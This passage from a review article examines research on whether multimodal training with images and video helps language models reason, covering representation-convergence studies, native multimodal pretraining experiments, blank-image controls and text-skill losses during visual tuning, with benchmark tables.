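- Further models read mixtures in which one type of content made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the total. The types were reasoning (code, mathematics and science) and descriptions of the visual world (objects, their properties and their positions).

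For the mixtures, a larger language model labelled the text in segments of 1,024 tokens. It marked 97 percent of the code as reasoning, but only 10 percent of the web pages.

Han and colleagues then added vision by late fusion. A frozen encoder, MetaCLIP, turned each image into 576 tokens. They trained a projector on a million captioned images, then fine-tuned on 3.5 million instruction examples, 2 million of which had images. They tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about images (such as GQA and MMBench), questions that need outside knowledge (such as ScienceQA and MathVista), reading text and charts (such as ChartQA), and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting, judging depth and visual IQ puzzles (such as Blink).

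Bigger models and more training text generally gave better scores, though the gains were uneven. Performance on reading text and charts depended much more on the model's size than on how much text it was trained on. On the vision-centric tasks, the best models were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text full of visual description, such as writing about art and food. In the mixtures, scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about 75 percent of the total. A little visual description helped a lot, but adding more soon made hardly any difference.

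Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two separate "priors", meaning abilities it acquires before seeing any images and later applies to them. One, the reasoning prior, comes from reasoning-heavy text. They tested the same text mixtures with two other image encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, and performance on the reasoning-heavy benchmarks rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders. This is the study's most convincing result because DINOv2 and MAE learned from images without captions, so the improvement can't depend on an encoder already trained on language.

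Models also gave longer explanations for their answers as the share of code reasoning in their training data rose from 0 to 100 percent. The average length grew from 8 words to 53, though some of that increase may just reflect a style learned from code. The share of explanations that another language model rated logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 percent, so most were still rated unsound.

The perception prior is harder to trace. Web pages gave the best results on general questions and on reading text, and no narrower kind of text consistently did the same. On a new test of whether an object is present in a picture, the model trained on web pages had its clearest lead with small and medium-sized objects. Perception also depended more on what came after the text. Its scores followed different patterns with different encoders, and fell most when Han and colleagues removed perception examples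 from the visual instruction data. (There were 1.8 million of those and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so the two removals were not equally severe.)

Across 105 models, scores on general questions correlated with scores on reading text at 0.37, and scores on knowledge correlated with scores on vision-centric tasks at 0.33. Correlations between the two pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. These correlations are modest evidence for dividing the ability in two.

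### The recommended mixture

Han and colleagues recommend a text mixture of 40 percent web pages, 35 percent code, 10 percent mathematics, 8 percent encyclopedias, 5 percent academic writing and 2 percent literature. About 52 percent of this text counts as reasoning and 15 percent as visual description. They compared it with the mixture that had done best on language tasks, which included 50 percent web pages, 20 percent literature and 20 percent code. For the largest test, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models, each on a trillion tokens of one mixture, and gave both more visual training than in the smaller runs.

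| Benchmark group | Language-first mixture | Recommended mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 |
| All 16 benchmarks | 37.32 | 38.64 | +1.32 |

The recommended mixture also did better on text, with a perplexity of 7.49 against 8.72, although it only pulled ahead after about 600 billion tokens.

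The differences in the table do not fit the theory of two priors very well. The recommended mixture contains much more reasoning, so the largest gains should be in the knowledge and vision-centric groups. Instead, the largest gains are in the two groups that Han and colleagues associate with perception. The reasoning prior may matter less at this scale, or the benchmark groups may not separate reasoning from perception cleanly.

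Another of their experiments suggests that the benchmarks are part of the problem. Before the usual training, they fine-tuned each 7-billion-parameter model on the visual questions without the pictures. This "blind" stage raised the knowledge score by about 2 points, roughly three times the gain from the better text mixture, but lowered the score for text and charts. A model can evidently answer some of these questions by guessing from the words, so some apparent visual reasoning may be based on the text of the questions instead.

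Even so, the trend holds across three encoders, which makes it hard to dismiss. Training a model on code and mathematics before it sees any pictures makes it better at answering questions about pictures later.

### Do text and images lead to the same place?

One explanation for this is that text and images both record the same world, so a model that learns enough from either will organize the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after the cave allegory that Tong and colleagues use to argue for visual data, but it implies that models can infer the underlying reality from either text or images.

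Two networks' vectors have different lengths and meanings, so nobody can compare them directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and listed the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

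$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is 1,024, $k$ is 10, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Better language models scored higher, but the top score was 0.16, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

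They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur close together from things that don't. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to two observations $a$ and $b$ approaches

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant, where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for words, so both networks learn the same similarities. Colours come close to this in practice. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from words that appear together as from pixels that appear together, and both resembled the way people perceive colours. This may also help explain how people born blind learn so much about appearances from language.

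But most things don't have exactly one picture and one description. A photograph can't easily express a belief in free speech, and no caption captures everything about a total solar eclipse. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the four people behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that this is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

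*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev, Efros and colleagues, 2026) retested the hypothesis by searching for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores fell much less for pairs of models trained on the same modality. In a small dataset, both models might match a car with the only other car. Among millions of items, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the nearest 1 percent of items counted as neighbours (150,000 out of 15 million), agreement stayed steady as the dataset grew. Vision and language models therefore agree about broad categories but disagree about the details within them. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so short captions are not the whole problem.

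Large networks can also score well by accident, because they have more dimensions and more layers in which a match might turn up. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by shuffling the captions and measuring the score that arose by chance. After the correction, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues found that models' representations also match beyond near neighbours in which items are related across the whole collection, but match much less in how far apart those items are.

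Researchers disagree about whether language models keep growing more similar to vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning benchmarks and found that similarity levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues across 21 language models if the captions are clean and informative. With such captions, similarity scores pass 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. Similarity to a vision model correlated with scores on general knowledge (0.66) and school science (0.73), but not significantly with scores on mathematical word problems. This bears on the transfer claim because it suggests that the two kinds of model share mostly knowledge about things, not the ability to reason.

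Size is also not the only factor in how closely a text model matches vision models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text model with 109 million parameters matched vision models more closely than a 72-billion-parameter language model did (0.184 versus 0.154). The smaller model was trained to predict representations, using the text accompanying 940 million web images.

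### What is left for visual data to add

If all data leads to the same representation, as the hypothesis holds, images should help a language model, and Huh and colleagues say that anyone who wants the best language model should train it on images too. But enough text should also lead to that representation without images, and the main benefit of pairing the two might be that a model learns from fewer examples. That would support the transfer claim and undermine the necessity claim. The later tests weaken both conclusions because they found that what the two modalities share is fairly coarse.

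The results of Han and colleagues are more useful for judging the value of visual data. If text already supplies much of the reasoning that a model applies to pictures, then the enormous quantity of video in the world overstates what video can add. A developer who adds images to a good language model is mostly paying for perception. That fits how little data it takes to connect the two. Ruthardt et al. (2026), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, joined a frozen language model to a frozen vision model with 563,000 captioned images and less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the result classified 51 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. (The vision model had of course already learned to see.)

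However, Han and colleagues measured transfer from text to images, and the transfer claim is about the opposite direction. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*. They gave language models an extra reward during training for representing captions similarly to how a vision model represents the matching images. This consistently improved the language models, both in pretraining and in fine-tuning. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence for the transfer claim than a correlation would be, although it still relies on captions to connect the images to words.

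Neither experiment involved large amounts of raw video. The standard set-up of Han and colleagues used about 3 million still images at 576 tokens each, or 1.7 billion visual tokens, which is roughly a millionth of the estimate for the world's video. The encoders had already been trained on many more images, but the language models had not, and Han and colleagues did not train any of the language models on text and images together from the start. Video might teach a model about motion and cause in ways that still images can't. They leave that open, though they suspect that some of the knowledge of time needed to understand video could come from reading stories.

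## Training on text, images and video together from the start

The most direct way to test the transfer claim is to train one model from scratch on text, train another on the same text with visual data added, and give both the same text-only questions. Groups at Meta and Tencent ran several versions of this test in 2026.

### Half a trillion visual tokens on top of the same text

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained models with 2.3 billion parameters, of which each token uses 1.5 billion. Their baseline read 520 billion tokens of text from DCLM, an open collection of web pages. Three other models read the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens:

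- raw video
- web images with their captions
- a mixture of both, plus videos labelled with actions

They measured perplexity on held-out pages from DCLM and on Notes, an in-house collection that resembles the training text less.

The model trained on raw video had the best perplexity of the three, and on DCLM it slightly beat the text-only baseline. The model trained on captioned images did worst. On Notes, all three were slightly worse than the baseline and ranked in the same order.

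Raw video is the only one of the three additions that contains no text, which seems a likelier explanation for its better result than video teaching a model more than still pictures do. Captions are written differently from ordinary web pages, and a model trained on billions of them gets worse at predicting those pages. Tong and colleagues checked this by converting 100,000 samples from each source into vectors and measuring the distance between the average caption and the average web page. The distance was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for those from the stock photo library Shutterstock, and 0.286 for captions written by another model. Captions further from web text worsened perplexity more, though three sources are not many to draw a trend from.

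The same team also trained models on much less data, combining 0 to 100 billion tokens of text with 0 to 100 billion tokens from Shutterstock, in steps of 25 billion. Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text made perplexity slightly better on DCLM and slightly worse on Notes. Adding text to a fixed amount of pictures consistently improved image generation.

The main comparison matched the models on text but not on computation. Tong and colleagues also plot perplexity against computation. In that plot, the multimodal models' perplexity is within 0.3 of the text-only models', better with one architecture and worse with another. It isn't clear whether the computation figures include the visual tokens.

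Perplexity is also an insensitive test of the transfer claim because it averages over every token, and most tokens on a web page take little reasoning to predict. A model could become much better at working out where objects are without its perplexity changing noticeably. The results are good evidence that a developer can add a huge amount of video without damaging a model's language ability, but they provide very little evidence about whether the video improves its reasoning.

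### Why text and images might compete

A network has a limited number of parameters, and each training step adjusts them to reduce the error on the current batch. Text and images compete when an adjustment makes the model better at images but worse at predicting the next word. Researchers call it synergy when the same adjustment helps with both. Many developers have assumed that competition is unavoidable and that learning to process images makes a model somewhat worse at language.

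Tong and colleagues attribute this to caption text and the design of the network, not to vision itself. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In their default design, text and visual tokens share the attention layers but use separate feed-forward networks. This adds parameters but no computation, because each token passes through only one of the two networks. In an otherwise identical model, switching from shared to separate feed-forward networks lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13.

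But the separation also limits what the main experiment can show. Video frames never pass through the feed-forward networks that process text. This helps keep video from harming language ability, but it also means that video can improve language only through the parts that remain shared, mainly attention.

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford looked more closely at competition. They trained models of the same size on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions, and varied what the images showed.

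| Images in training | Change in text perplexity, compared with text alone |
|---|---|
| A single flat colour | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video clips | +0.052 |
| Stock photographs | +0.075 |

Lower perplexity is better, so training on flat colours and noise improved the model's English, while training on real photographs and video made it slightly worse. To check whether the extra computation explained these differences, the researchers also trained a model that processed the images but was not trained to predict them. It performed about as well as the text-only baseline, so the effects come from learning to predict the images.

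These changes are small, since perplexities in the similar models of Tong and colleagues run from about 12 to 16. Surprisingly, a plain red square improved text prediction more than photographs of the world did, even though it contains no information about physics, space or people. A slight improvement in perplexity is therefore not good evidence that a model has learned about the world from visual data. The same applies to the slight improvement from raw video, which the Meta and Oxford team did not reproduce in their smaller runs. The team's photographs also came mostly without captions, so caption text alone probably doesn't explain the slight harm from training on them.

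The researchers argue that training on images always both helps and hurts language. It helps somewhat through the shared layers, but complicated images use up capacity, which eventually outweighs the help. They tested this with the flat colours by varying which layers text and image tokens shared. When the tokens shared every layer, even flat colours raised text perplexity by 0.272. With separate feed-forward networks, perplexity instead improved by 0.211, as the table shows. Separating attention too reduced the improvement to 0.045, and separating everything almost eliminated it.

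Tong and colleagues also tested how much text and images share within a model when training determines the split. They trained a mixture of experts with 256 small sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. Each token uses about 16 of them, and the researchers recorded which ones text and image tokens were routed to. They counted an expert as a text expert if text tokens were routed to it more than three times as often as image tokens. Most were text experts, even though half the training data was visual and the training method encouraged even use. Text experts were most dominant in the early layers, while later layers had more vision experts and more that served both. Much of the model thus became specialized even though it could have been shared, which is a reason to expect modest transfer between text and images.

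### How much language helps vision

The Meta and Oxford team held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added as much as 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose in all four groups of visual benchmarks, with the largest relative gains on questions that need outside knowledge and on reading text and charts. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the text also reduced errors on images that the model generated without a prompt. Language must therefore help image generation for some reason besides the one Tong and colleagues had suggested, which is that prompts are in words.

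The reverse experiment did not support the transfer claim. The team held text at 50 billion tokens, added up to 200 billion tokens of captioned images, and trained the model to generate the captions. Its average score on 11 text benchmarks, mostly of common sense and general knowledge, fell slightly, even though it had by then processed five times as many tokens as the text-only baseline and so used more computation. Training the model to generate the images instead caused small fluctuations in the scores, with no clear trend.

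The results for visual questions were more encouraging. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of raw video, captioned images or plain text. Every model trained on a mixture answered visual questions better than the questions-only model. The team found a similar pattern for predicting what a moving robot will see. Repeated questions may explain part of the gap. Cambrian-7M, the set of visual questions that the team uses for fine-tuning, has about 7 million examples, and each would need to hold about 14,000 tokens to fill 100 billion without repeats. Still, unlabelled video improved answers to written questions about pictures. This supports the visual-skill claim, and it matters to developers because unlabelled video is so plentiful. Plain text also helped, as Han and colleagues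 would have predicted.

Learning to generate images of something may also not help a model answer questions about it. The Meta and Oxford team tested this with CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple solid shapes. For each scene, the model learned to generate the image from a description, to write a caption and to answer questions. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from some of these tasks. A model trained to generate yellow objects, but without yellow in its captions or questions, answered questions about yellow no better than a model trained without yellow at all. The same was true of shapes. Knowledge of size, number and position carried over from captions and questions to image generation, but hardly at all in the other direction, apart from a small gain in counting.

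However, when the researchers then trained both models on data with the missing colour or shape restored, the one that had generated it in images learned to answer questions about it much faster. Its average accuracy over this retraining was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than the other model's. The image training had therefore taught the model something useful, but the model couldn't use it in words until it had some examples connecting it to text. This suggests that a model can learn from images even when its scores on text benchmarks stay flat, and that raw video may need some accompanying text before it helps with reasoning in words.

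### Mazes and maps described in words

The strongest positive results come from *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, by Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They trained models of six sizes, using from 71 million to 3 billion parameters per token. Each training run used 250 billion tokens of text plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and illustrated web pages.

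Their set-up avoids two of the problems with the Meta experiments. It has no pretrained vision encoder, so the models can't pick up knowledge of captions from one, and it doesn't reserve layers for either kind of data. The models learn only to predict text, with the images as context. This uses visual data more narrowly than predicting the next frame of a video does, but it directly trains the models to connect images with words.

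The largest models averaged 44.77 percent on 16 text benchmarks when trained without multimodal data, and 45.50, 45.21 and 46.03 percent when trained with 25, 50 and 75 billion multimodal tokens, respectively. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, logic and common sense, so a large general gain in reasoning should have raised these averages noticeably.

Results differed on one of the 16, SpatialEval, which includes questions about mazes and maps that a model can answer entirely from text. The table compares models trained without multimodal data to models trained with 75 billion tokens of it.

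| Parameters used per token | Text only (%) | With multimodal data (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.24 | 27.94 | −0.30 |
| 128 million | 27.89 | 30.17 | +2.28 |
| 340 million | 26.40 | 32.39 | +5.99 |
| 590 million | 29.87 | 38.93 | +9.06 |
| 874 million | 32.65 | 33.07 | +0.42 |
| 3 billion | 35.95 | 41.43 | +5.48 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with model size. Larger models tend to gain more than the two smallest, but the increase is uneven. The gain is largest at 590 million parameters, and there is almost none at 874 million.

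Scores also fluctuate during training. The 3-billion-parameter text-only model scored 40.28 percent after 225 billion tokens and 35.95 percent after 250 billion, so the last row of the table records it at a low point. Averaging each model's last four checkpoints gives a steadier comparison. The text-only model averages 38.1 percent, and the models with 25, 50 and 75 billion multimodal tokens average 39.3, 36.6 and 42.1 percent. The model with the most visual data still scores highest, about 4 points above the text-only model. But the one with 50 billion multimodal tokens scores below the text-only model, which doesn't fit the idea that more pictures steadily improve spatial reasoning.

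The multimodal data included text, such as captions and the words on illustrated web pages. Some of that text presumably describes where things are, and a model might have learned about space from it. The multimodal models also used up to 30 percent more computation.

### The same text with the pictures blanked out

Wu and colleagues dealt with both problems in *More Than Seeing*, the experiment that replaces every image patch with the same blank vector. The model with images appears to be the earlier paper's model with 75 billion multimodal tokens, since the scores match on all 15 shared benchmarks at every checkpoint. The two papers are therefore best read as one experiment with three versions of the model, not as independent confirmations of each other. The table gives the largest models' final scores in percent.

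| Text benchmark | Text only | Added text, blank images | Added text, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 45.36 | 45.75 | 46.33 |
| Graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 19.95 | 20.17 | 22.00 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.75 | 53.83 | 52.39 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 26.70 | 26.25 | 26.30 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 48.68 | 52.12 | 54.23 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 44.97 | 45.04 | 40.84 |

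The image-trained model scored almost 4 points higher than the text-only model on school mathematics, but the model with blank images scored even higher, so the pictures can't explain the gain.

Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models are weaker evidence than they look. The model with real images beat the one with blanks on SuperGPQA at all 13 checkpoints, but checkpoints from a single run are not independent, and a run can be better or worse for reasons unrelated to its data. At 874 million parameters, the text-only model scored 17.12 percent on the same benchmark, against 14.90 percent for the model with real images. Repeated runs would be needed to tell how much of that gap is due to chance.

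On mazes and maps, the model with real images still leads the control with blank images by about 4.5 points, averaged over the last four checkpoints. That is close to its lead over the text-only model, though the two gaps are only roughly comparable because the later paper used different prompts, with five worked examples instead of one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the images rather than the accompanying words.

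*More Than Seeing* also extends the test to 15 text-only spatial benchmarks. The largest model scored 44.25 percent when trained with images and 39.87 percent when trained with blanks. This final gap is larger than the average of 1.9 points across all 13 checkpoints, and at three of them the model trained with blanks was very slightly ahead. Among the smaller models, the final gap ranged from zero to 3.6 points and did not grow steadily with size.

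Averaged over the training run, images added 2.9 points on locating objects in a described scene, 3.0 on following routes and 5.2 on planning how to stack blocks. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was under 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tasks with larger gains all require a model to keep track of an arrangement, often while it changes, whereas explicit rules or background knowledge can help a lot with the others. This is plausible, but they grouped the tasks themselves and acknowledge that the demands overlap. The lack of a steady gain in physical common sense is a little surprising, because people often argue that text leaves it out.

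The model trained with images solved 27.6 percent of the block-stacking problems, compared with 21.0 percent for the model trained with blanks. In each problem, the model reads a list of blocks on a table and a description of a tower, and has to write out every move. One illegal move means failure. In one ten-block problem, the model trained with images wrote all 18 moves correctly in four attempts out of four. The model trained with blanks stacked three blocks and stopped in its first attempt. This was typical of its mistakes. Of its 1,964 attempts, 1,121 contained only legal moves but missed the goal, and most of those were too short to have reached it. The model trained with images had 523 such failures, but more of its attempts contained an illegal move (882 against 427), often because it tried to pick up a block that it had just covered.

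So images appear to help the model work towards a whole arrangement, but they don't make it more careful about each step. Part of the difference could also be a greater tendency to keep writing, which matters a lot in this test. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Wu and colleagues read the explanations behind 27 accepted answers that models of all sizes gave to a fixed set of problems, and found that 13 were consistent and nine contained serious errors.

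This is the best evidence so far for the transfer claim, but it supports only a narrow version of it, that images improve some spatial reasoning in words by a few points in models far smaller than the leading ones. It offers little support for the necessity claim, because the model trained with blanks also learned to solve these problems. That model's score rose from 29.05 to 39.87 percent as it grew from 874 million to 3 billion parameters, a gain about two and a half times the final advantage that images gave the larger model.

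### Seeing first, reading first, or both at once

The Meta and Oxford team divided one trillion tokens into text (half), understanding images (a quarter) and generating images (a quarter). They trained models on the three parts one after another, in all six possible orders, and trained another model on everything mixed together. The mixed model had better visual results than any of the others. Starting with vision, as children do years before they read, had no special benefit. One problem with training in stages was that the models forgot earlier stages, and mixing in 12.5 percent of earlier material helped only a little.

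Developers usually train on text first. In another experiment with one trillion tokens, the team began with between 0 and 800 billion tokens of pure text, then switched to an even mixture of text and visual data. Nearly all the visual scores got worse the later the switch came, while the benefit to language levelled off at between 600 and 800 billion tokens of pure text. But a later switch also meant less visual data. The model that started with the mixture trained on 500 billion visual tokens, and the one that switched after 800 billion trained on only 100 billion, so this experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

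*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested how earlier training on text affects what a model learns from images. It compared models already trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, after giving each the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training. The more text a model had been trained on beforehand, the less attention it paid to the image tokens when captioning a picture, and the weaker the signals in its visual feed-forward networks. The paper calls this "vision laziness" and explains that a model which already predicts text well can often guess a caption from its earlier words, so training gives it less pressure to learn from the picture.

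## Adding images and video to a language model that is already trained

Most developers add vision to a finished language model by late fusion. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, describe how Microsoft did it. They joined a SigLIP 2 encoder to a language model called Phi-4-Reasoning and trained the result in three stages:

1. With the encoder and the language model frozen, they trained only the projector between them, on 1.4 billion tokens of captioned images.
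2. They unfroze everything and trained on 188.5 billion tokens of questions and instructions about single images.
3. They trained on another 12 billion tokens of long documents, sets of several images, and safety data.

That comes to about 200 billion tokens, while Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 each used more than a trillion for their multimodal training.

The second stage adjusts the language model's own parameters so that it can answer questions about pictures. This training can make the model somewhat worse at handling text.

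### Text skills lost in visual tuning

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) extracted the language model from each of six released vision-language models and compared it with a text-only model from the same family. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, all six scored 1.8 to 18.7 points lower than their text-only counterparts. Typical failures were writing an essay shorter than the required 1,200 words and shortening the required exact phrase "My answer is maybe" to "My answer". Scores on knowledge tests fell much less.

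Any further training might do this, so Choi and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two related models, one with further training on text alone and the other with visual training. The table shows the difference in points between each model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Text test | Further text training | Visual training |
|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 0.0 | −9.6 |
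| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +5.5 | −14.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| Emotional understanding (EQ-Bench) | −2.2 | −11.2 |

These are released models whose training differed in many ways, but the gap is large and runs the same way on all four tests.

Choi and colleagues attribute the losses to a disruption in how the model distributes its attention. Language models direct a large share of their attention to one of the first tokens in a text, almost regardless of what it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink because it absorbs attention that would otherwise spread over irrelevant words. Visual tuning can weaken the sink, and Choi and colleagues think the model then loses track of exact wording. In InternVL3, the first position received 0.005 percent of the attention and the model lost 8.9 points on IFEval, compared with 74 percent and 1.8 points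 in its successor, InternVL3.5. Across six models, the strength of the sink in the text-only model predicted the order of the losses almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), but six models is a small sample, and successive releases differ in much more than their sinks.

A model can score low because it gives no answer, even if its reasoning hasn't become worse. Cambrian-1-8B scored close to zero on text-only mathematics and science, and *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs* (2026) attributes this mostly to missing answers. On GPQA, 99.49 percent of the model's outputs were blank.

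Developers can reduce the damage by mixing plain text into the visual training, freezing the language model, or training only small add-on components. Choosing image data with more language in it seems to help less. *LinguDistill* (2026) reports that this gained a small model around 1 percent or less on three text-only tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers, can also lower scores on text-only mathematics when the problems include images, according to *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025). But the damage isn't inevitable. The tuning method in *Staying VIGILant* (2026) changed scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K by less than 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

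### A stage of raw video

Hwang and colleagues, at Meta, added a stage of training on raw video between the text training and the image tuning. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and cut 7 million clips from 17 million YouTube videos. Each clip has 16 frames, spaced five seconds apart. Together the clips cover roughly 150,000 hours of footage, more than nine times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

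The encoder turned the clips into 64.4 billion visual tokens, about 576 per frame. The language model read each clip's tokens row by row and frame by frame, and a small extra network used the model's output to predict the next token. The loss was the cosine distance between the predicted and actual tokens, averaged over the clip.

The next token is nearly always the neighbouring patch of the same frame. Only 15 of the roughly 9,200 predictions per clip cross from one frame to the next. Much of the task is therefore completing a still picture, with earlier frames as a guide.

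After one pass through the clips, Hwang and colleagues tuned the model on 3.9 million images with text. They tuned a second copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the same data, without the video. In two further versions, they replaced the visual target with a larger model's caption of either the current frame or the next one. The table gives average scores in percent after image tuning.

| What the model predicted in the extra stage | 4 video tests | 10 image tests | 14 text tests |
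|---|---|---|---|
| No extra stage | 49.67 | 48.72 | 48.03 |
| Caption of the current frame | 51.28 | 48.77 | 47.44 |
| Caption of the next frame | 52.51 | 53.54 | 47.40 |
| Next visual token | 52.59 | 53.80 | 48.89 |

Training on raw video raised scores by 2.9 points on video tests and 5.1 on image tests, which is good support for the claim about visual skill. Training on captions of the next frame worked about as well, but captions of the current frame did not improve image scores. Predicting what comes next may therefore matter more than whether the prediction is an image or text. Developers can get these gains from video without paying to caption it.

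It is less clear that the model learned from the motion in the video. The largest gains were on reading charts (8.2 points) and documents (6.4 points), while TempCompass, which tests fine-grained reasoning about time, rose by only 1.5 points. If the model had mainly learned about motion, one would expect TempCompass to rise the most. The model without the video stage also had far less practice with visual tokens of any kind, which could explain the gains instead. Hwang and colleagues say that training on shuffled frames would help separate these explanations, but leave that to future work.

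The gains also stopped early. After 30 percent of the video, average scores had risen by 4.9 points on images and 3.1 on video. Both averages changed by less than half a point over the rest of training, so about 100,000 hours of footage added almost nothing. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use all the world's video this way, though a larger model, or one trained on more closely spaced frames, might keep improving for longer.

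### What the video did for text

The text average rose from 48.0 to 48.9, but this gain does not appear to support the transfer claim once the original Qwen3-1.7B is included in the comparison.

| Text test | Original model | Images only | Video, then images |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.41 | 49.92 | 54.77 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 45.63 | 27.98 | 29.17 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 38.89 | 23.92 | 29.40 |
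| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.35 | 61.16 | 60.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 18.00 | 19.50 | 17.50 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 43.06 | 44.25 | 44.44 |
| Average of all 14 | 51.38 | 48.03 | 48.89 |

Image tuning lowered the model's score for school mathematics by 23.5 points, or by 18.6 points when the video stage came first. The video stage prevented about a fifth of the loss, but the resulting model was still much worse at mathematics than the one Hwang and colleagues started with. They suggest that the video had already adapted the language model to visual tokens, so image tuning had less to change.

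Nearly all of the rise in the average comes from GSM8K, MATH500 and BBH, which gained a total of 11.5 points, while the other eleven tests gained about half a point combined. The 5.5-point gain on BBH may be due to chance, because Hwang and colleagues found that two tuning runs from the same starting point could differ by 11.7 points on that test. A difference of that size on BBH alone would move the 14-test average by 0.8 points, almost the entire reported improvement.

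The image tuning also included no plain text, which is usually mixed in to prevent this kind of loss. If it had, there might have been much less damage for the video to prevent. The experiment therefore shows that a model can train on raw video and keep its text skills, but it gives no evidence that the video improves them.

### When to bring in the images

The timing of visual training might also affect how much it helps or hurts. Keh and colleagues trained 300 models to study this and related choices. For the timing experiment, they took saved copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from various points in its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text. They trained each copy on another 28 billion tokens, a tenth of them from captioned images, and then tuned it on visual instructions.

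Scores on both visual and text tests rose with the amount of text training done before images were added, up to the copy that had completed 80 percent of that training. Adding images to that copy produced scores 2 percent higher, on average across six tasks, than adding them to the finished model.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, shrinks as training goes on. Keh and colleagues point out that by the end it was too small for the model to learn much from images, so they had to raise it again for the finished model but not for the 80 percent copy. The copy's advantage may come from avoiding that sudden increase and have little to do with when a model first sees images.

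These results seem to contradict the Meta and Oxford team's finding that visual scores mostly got worse the later images were added. But in that experiment, models that started on images later also saw fewer of them, whereas Keh and colleagues gave every copy the same number of visual tokens.

For the copy that was 80 percent through its training, the best share of visual tokens was between 10 and 20 percent. A little image data slightly raised its text scores. The final tuning on visual instructions did more harm. Visual scores improved and text scores declined for up to four passes through that data, and both got worse with further passes.

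### A shortcut that pictures break

Visual training has greatly improved performance on one kind of text-only task, and researchers have a fairly detailed explanation of why. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues gave models long lists of facts, such as who likes which food and who lives in which city. They then asked where the person who likes oranges lives, which requires finding the person and then the city. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0 percent correctly, compared with 62.6 percent for Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built from.

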